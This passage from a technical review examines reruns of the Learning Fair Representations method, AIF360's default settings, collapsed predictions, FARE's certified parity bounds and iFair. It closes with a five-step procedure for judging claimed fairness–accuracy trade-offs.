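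Cerrato and colleagues then used automated model search to predict the protected attribute from each representation. For LFR and the other methods that involve no randomness or rounding, the models it found predicted the attribute well above chance at many or all strengths of the fairness term. They explain this with a theorem that a network whose layers map different inputs to different outputs keeps all the information about the group. LFR's encoder does not quite meet that condition because it can give people with different records the same mixture of prototypes, though such exact matches may be rare in a finite dataset.

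Badran, Côté and colleagues (2022), in *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?*, compared LFR with two other pre-processing methods over ten random splits. LFR usually brought the groups' acceptance rates closest together, but it was the only one of the three that significantly reduced performance. They label the performance score "accuracy" in their table, but it is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives found).

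A classifier that labels everyone positive has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of positive labels. The last column uses shares of 24, 53 and 70 per cent.

| Dataset | F1, original data | F1, LFR | F1, yes to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.484 | 0.404 | 0.386 |
| COMPAS | 0.701 | 0.686 | 0.693 |
| German Credit | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.824 |

These scores are for logistic regression. On every dataset, LFR's F1 is within 0.02 of the F1 from always answering yes. This does not prove that LFR's predictions were nearly constant, because very different classifiers can have the same F1. But the small improvement on German Credit could simply mean that the classifier accepted more people.

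The form of the predictions also matters. According to *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark that includes LFR, the performance of two other methods dropped significantly because they do not optimise for probability scores, while a method that does optimise for them showed no drop.

### Software defaults and collapsed models

Chen, Cerrato, Badran and their colleagues all ran the AIF360 version of LFR, which derives from a third party's code rather than from Zemel and colleagues' own. The reruns therefore test a single implementation, and a fault in it would affect all of their results.

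When AIF360 transforms a dataset, it replaces the labels as well as the records. The new labels are LFR's own predictions, converted to yes or no with a default cut-off of 0.5. A classifier trained on the result therefore learns to imitate LFR, which changes what a rerun measures. A bank that received only the representation would train on its own repayment records instead, and might do better.

The default weights also strongly favour parity, with A_y = 1 for the labels and A_z = 50 for parity. On Adult, perfect predictions would lower the average log loss by about 0.55 compared with giving everyone the same probability. If the program averages the log loss over people, a parity loss of 0.011 is enough to cancel this gain. Lale, another library that offers AIF360's LFR, reverses these defaults, with A_y = 50 and A_z = 1. Perfect predictions would then lower the total loss by about 27, while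 the worst possible parity would add 2. Two users who both report "LFR with default settings" may therefore have trained for nearly opposite goals.

In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) counted the positive labels before and after LFR, again with software built on AIF360. The fourth column of the table, calculated from their counts, gives the highest share of new labels that could match the original ones.

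| Dataset | Positive before | Positive after | Highest possible match | Match if everyone gets the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 23.9% | 9.5% | 85.6% | 76.1% |
| COMPAS | 53.0% | 3.1% | 50.1% | 53.0% |
| German Credit | 70.0% | 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

On German Credit, LFR gave every record the same label. On COMPAS, it nearly did so, and its labels must be less accurate than a constant prediction. On Adult, at least 60 per cent of high earners lost their positive label. Oldfield and colleagues say that LFR removed all the positive labels on Adult and COMPAS, but their table shows that 4,664 remained on Adult and 161 on COMPAS.

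Consistency rose from between 0.60 and 0.72 to a perfect 1 on all three datasets. Even on Adult, where the labels still vary, this is weak evidence of individual fairness. AIF360 finds neighbours among the records in the dataset it receives, which after LFR are the transformed ones. LFR predicts labels from the same prototype probabilities it uses to rebuild the records, so people with neighbouring transformed records tend to get the same label. People who were neighbours in the original data may still have received different labels.

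*An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) reports a similar collapse. On a credit approval dataset, LFR followed by a nearest-neighbour classifier scored best on five fairness measures. Its accuracy was 55.9 per cent and its balanced accuracy exactly 50 per cent, the same balanced accuracy a classifier would get by giving everyone the same decision. With three other classifiers, LFR's balanced accuracy was between 50.6 and 55.2 per cent. The best fairness-aware method in the study reached 85.8 per cent.

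The most recent rerun, *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), tested AIF360's methods on real data and on artificial records generated with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one person's data. Of the three pre-processing methods, LFR had the smallest gaps between groups over 20 random seeds, but it substantially reduced accuracy and F1. Its results varied so much between seeds that the confidence intervals dominated the plots, so the paper left them out. This makes the plots easier to read but hides the variability, which is one of LFR's main drawbacks.

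On some datasets, notably COMPAS, LFR occasionally produced data with only one label, so no classifier could be trained on it. If a researcher averages over only the seeds whose runs finished, the worst runs are left out and the method looks better than it is.

The reruns also use different versions of COMPAS. Angelozzi and Arcolezi's has 5,050 people and seven attributes, Oldfield and colleagues' has 5,278 people, and Chen and colleagues' has 6,167. Lahoti and colleagues' version had 431 columns. Thirty prototypes can discard most of the information in 431 columns but need not discard any from seven, so an accuracy loss measured on one version may not carry over to another.

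There is less independent evidence on iFair than on LFR. Of these reruns, only the comparison in *iFlipper* includes iFair, and the others concentrate on group fairness. FairDiverse, a library for fair search and recommendation, includes both LFR and iFair. Its LFR comes from the same third-party code as AIF360's, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation. Its version of Lahoti and colleagues' iFair expects the protected attribute in the last column of the data, so a user who has another column there risks protecting the wrong feature. An attribute spread over several one-hot columns does not fit this format.

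According to the Holistic AI library's documentation, the representations learned by Zemel and colleagues' method do not retain information about group membership. Cerrato and colleagues' tests of AIF360's version of the method contradict this.

### Newer census data, images and search

In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) plot whole trade-off curves instead of picking one model, using Health and ACSIncome, a newer US census dataset also used to predict income. FARE's encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. Because the number of cells is finite, the producer can estimate each group's share of every cell and prove a limit on the parity gap of any classifier a bank might train. FARE's highest accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points below that of a classifier with no fairness constraint.

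Jovanović and colleagues also show why testing one downstream classifier is not enough to judge a representation's fairness. For one representation of the Health data, their standard classifier had an accuracy of 79.3 per cent and a parity gap of 26.2 points. They trained 24 others on the same representation, half to maximise accuracy and half to maximise unfairness. Some, including some trained for accuracy, had a larger gap than the standard classifier, but none had a gap above the proven limit of 39.1 points.

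FARE's results on new tasks are weaker. With the parity gap held to 5 points, its accuracy in predicting four groups of medical conditions ranged from 63.0 to 72.1 per cent. If the label shares match those in Ruoss and colleagues' version of the data, this is 0.7 to 1.6 points better than a constant prediction.

FARE's guarantee covers groups, not individuals. One of its cells on ACSIncome holds university graduates over 24 with managerial, business or scientific jobs. A 24-year-old with an otherwise identical record falls into a different cell, and a bank may treat the two people differently.

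*The Prototype Fairness Illusion*, a paper on the open repository Zenodo, reports 51.95 per cent accuracy for ordinary LFR on photographs of celebrities, and 92.08 per cent for an extension that compares learned image features instead of pixels. According to the paper, LFR fails because distances between pixels make every prototype almost equally likely for every face.

This explanation needs checking, because pixel distances alone would normally make one prototype far more likely than the others. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If one prototype is closer than another by an average of 0.001 per value in squared distance, the total difference is 12.3, and with weights of 1 the softmax makes the closer prototype more than 200,000 times as likely. Nearly equal probabilities therefore require very small feature weights or nearly identical prototypes, which suggests a problem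 with training. The reported log loss of 0.693 during the first 14 rounds of training is consistent with a collapse, since a model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 has that loss.

The paper's summary reports accuracy, parity and how well the protected attribute can be predicted, but no measure of individual fairness. Its 92.08 per cent figure therefore cannot show how much accuracy would be lost by treating similar faces alike. LASSI's experiments measure this by reporting accuracy together with the share of faces that have a certificate of individual fairness. For search results, iFair's tests on Xing and Airbnb report ranking quality together with consistency.

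### A procedure for judging a claimed trade-off

A reader can test a claim that a representation is fair at little cost in five steps:

1. Calculate every reported score for a constant prediction, and find out what share of people received a yes. A high fairness score means little if the method predicts no better than the constant.
2. Train the same classifier on the masked data, which lack only the protected attribute. The difference shows what the encoder adds to simple deletion.
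3. Look for an AUC calculated from probabilities, and for the balanced accuracy of the final decisions. Check that the consistency score uses neighbours from the original records.
4. Plot AUC against consistency for every trained model, including those with a fairness weight of zero. Then draw a straight line from the classifier trained on the original data to the constant prediction, at an AUC of 0.5 and a consistency of 1. A batch lottery can reach any point on this line, so a useful method has to lie above it.
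5. Repeat the experiment with different splits and random starts, and report the spread as well as the mean. Count the runs that failed or collapsed to one prediction, because a producer who trains the encoder only once might get one of them.
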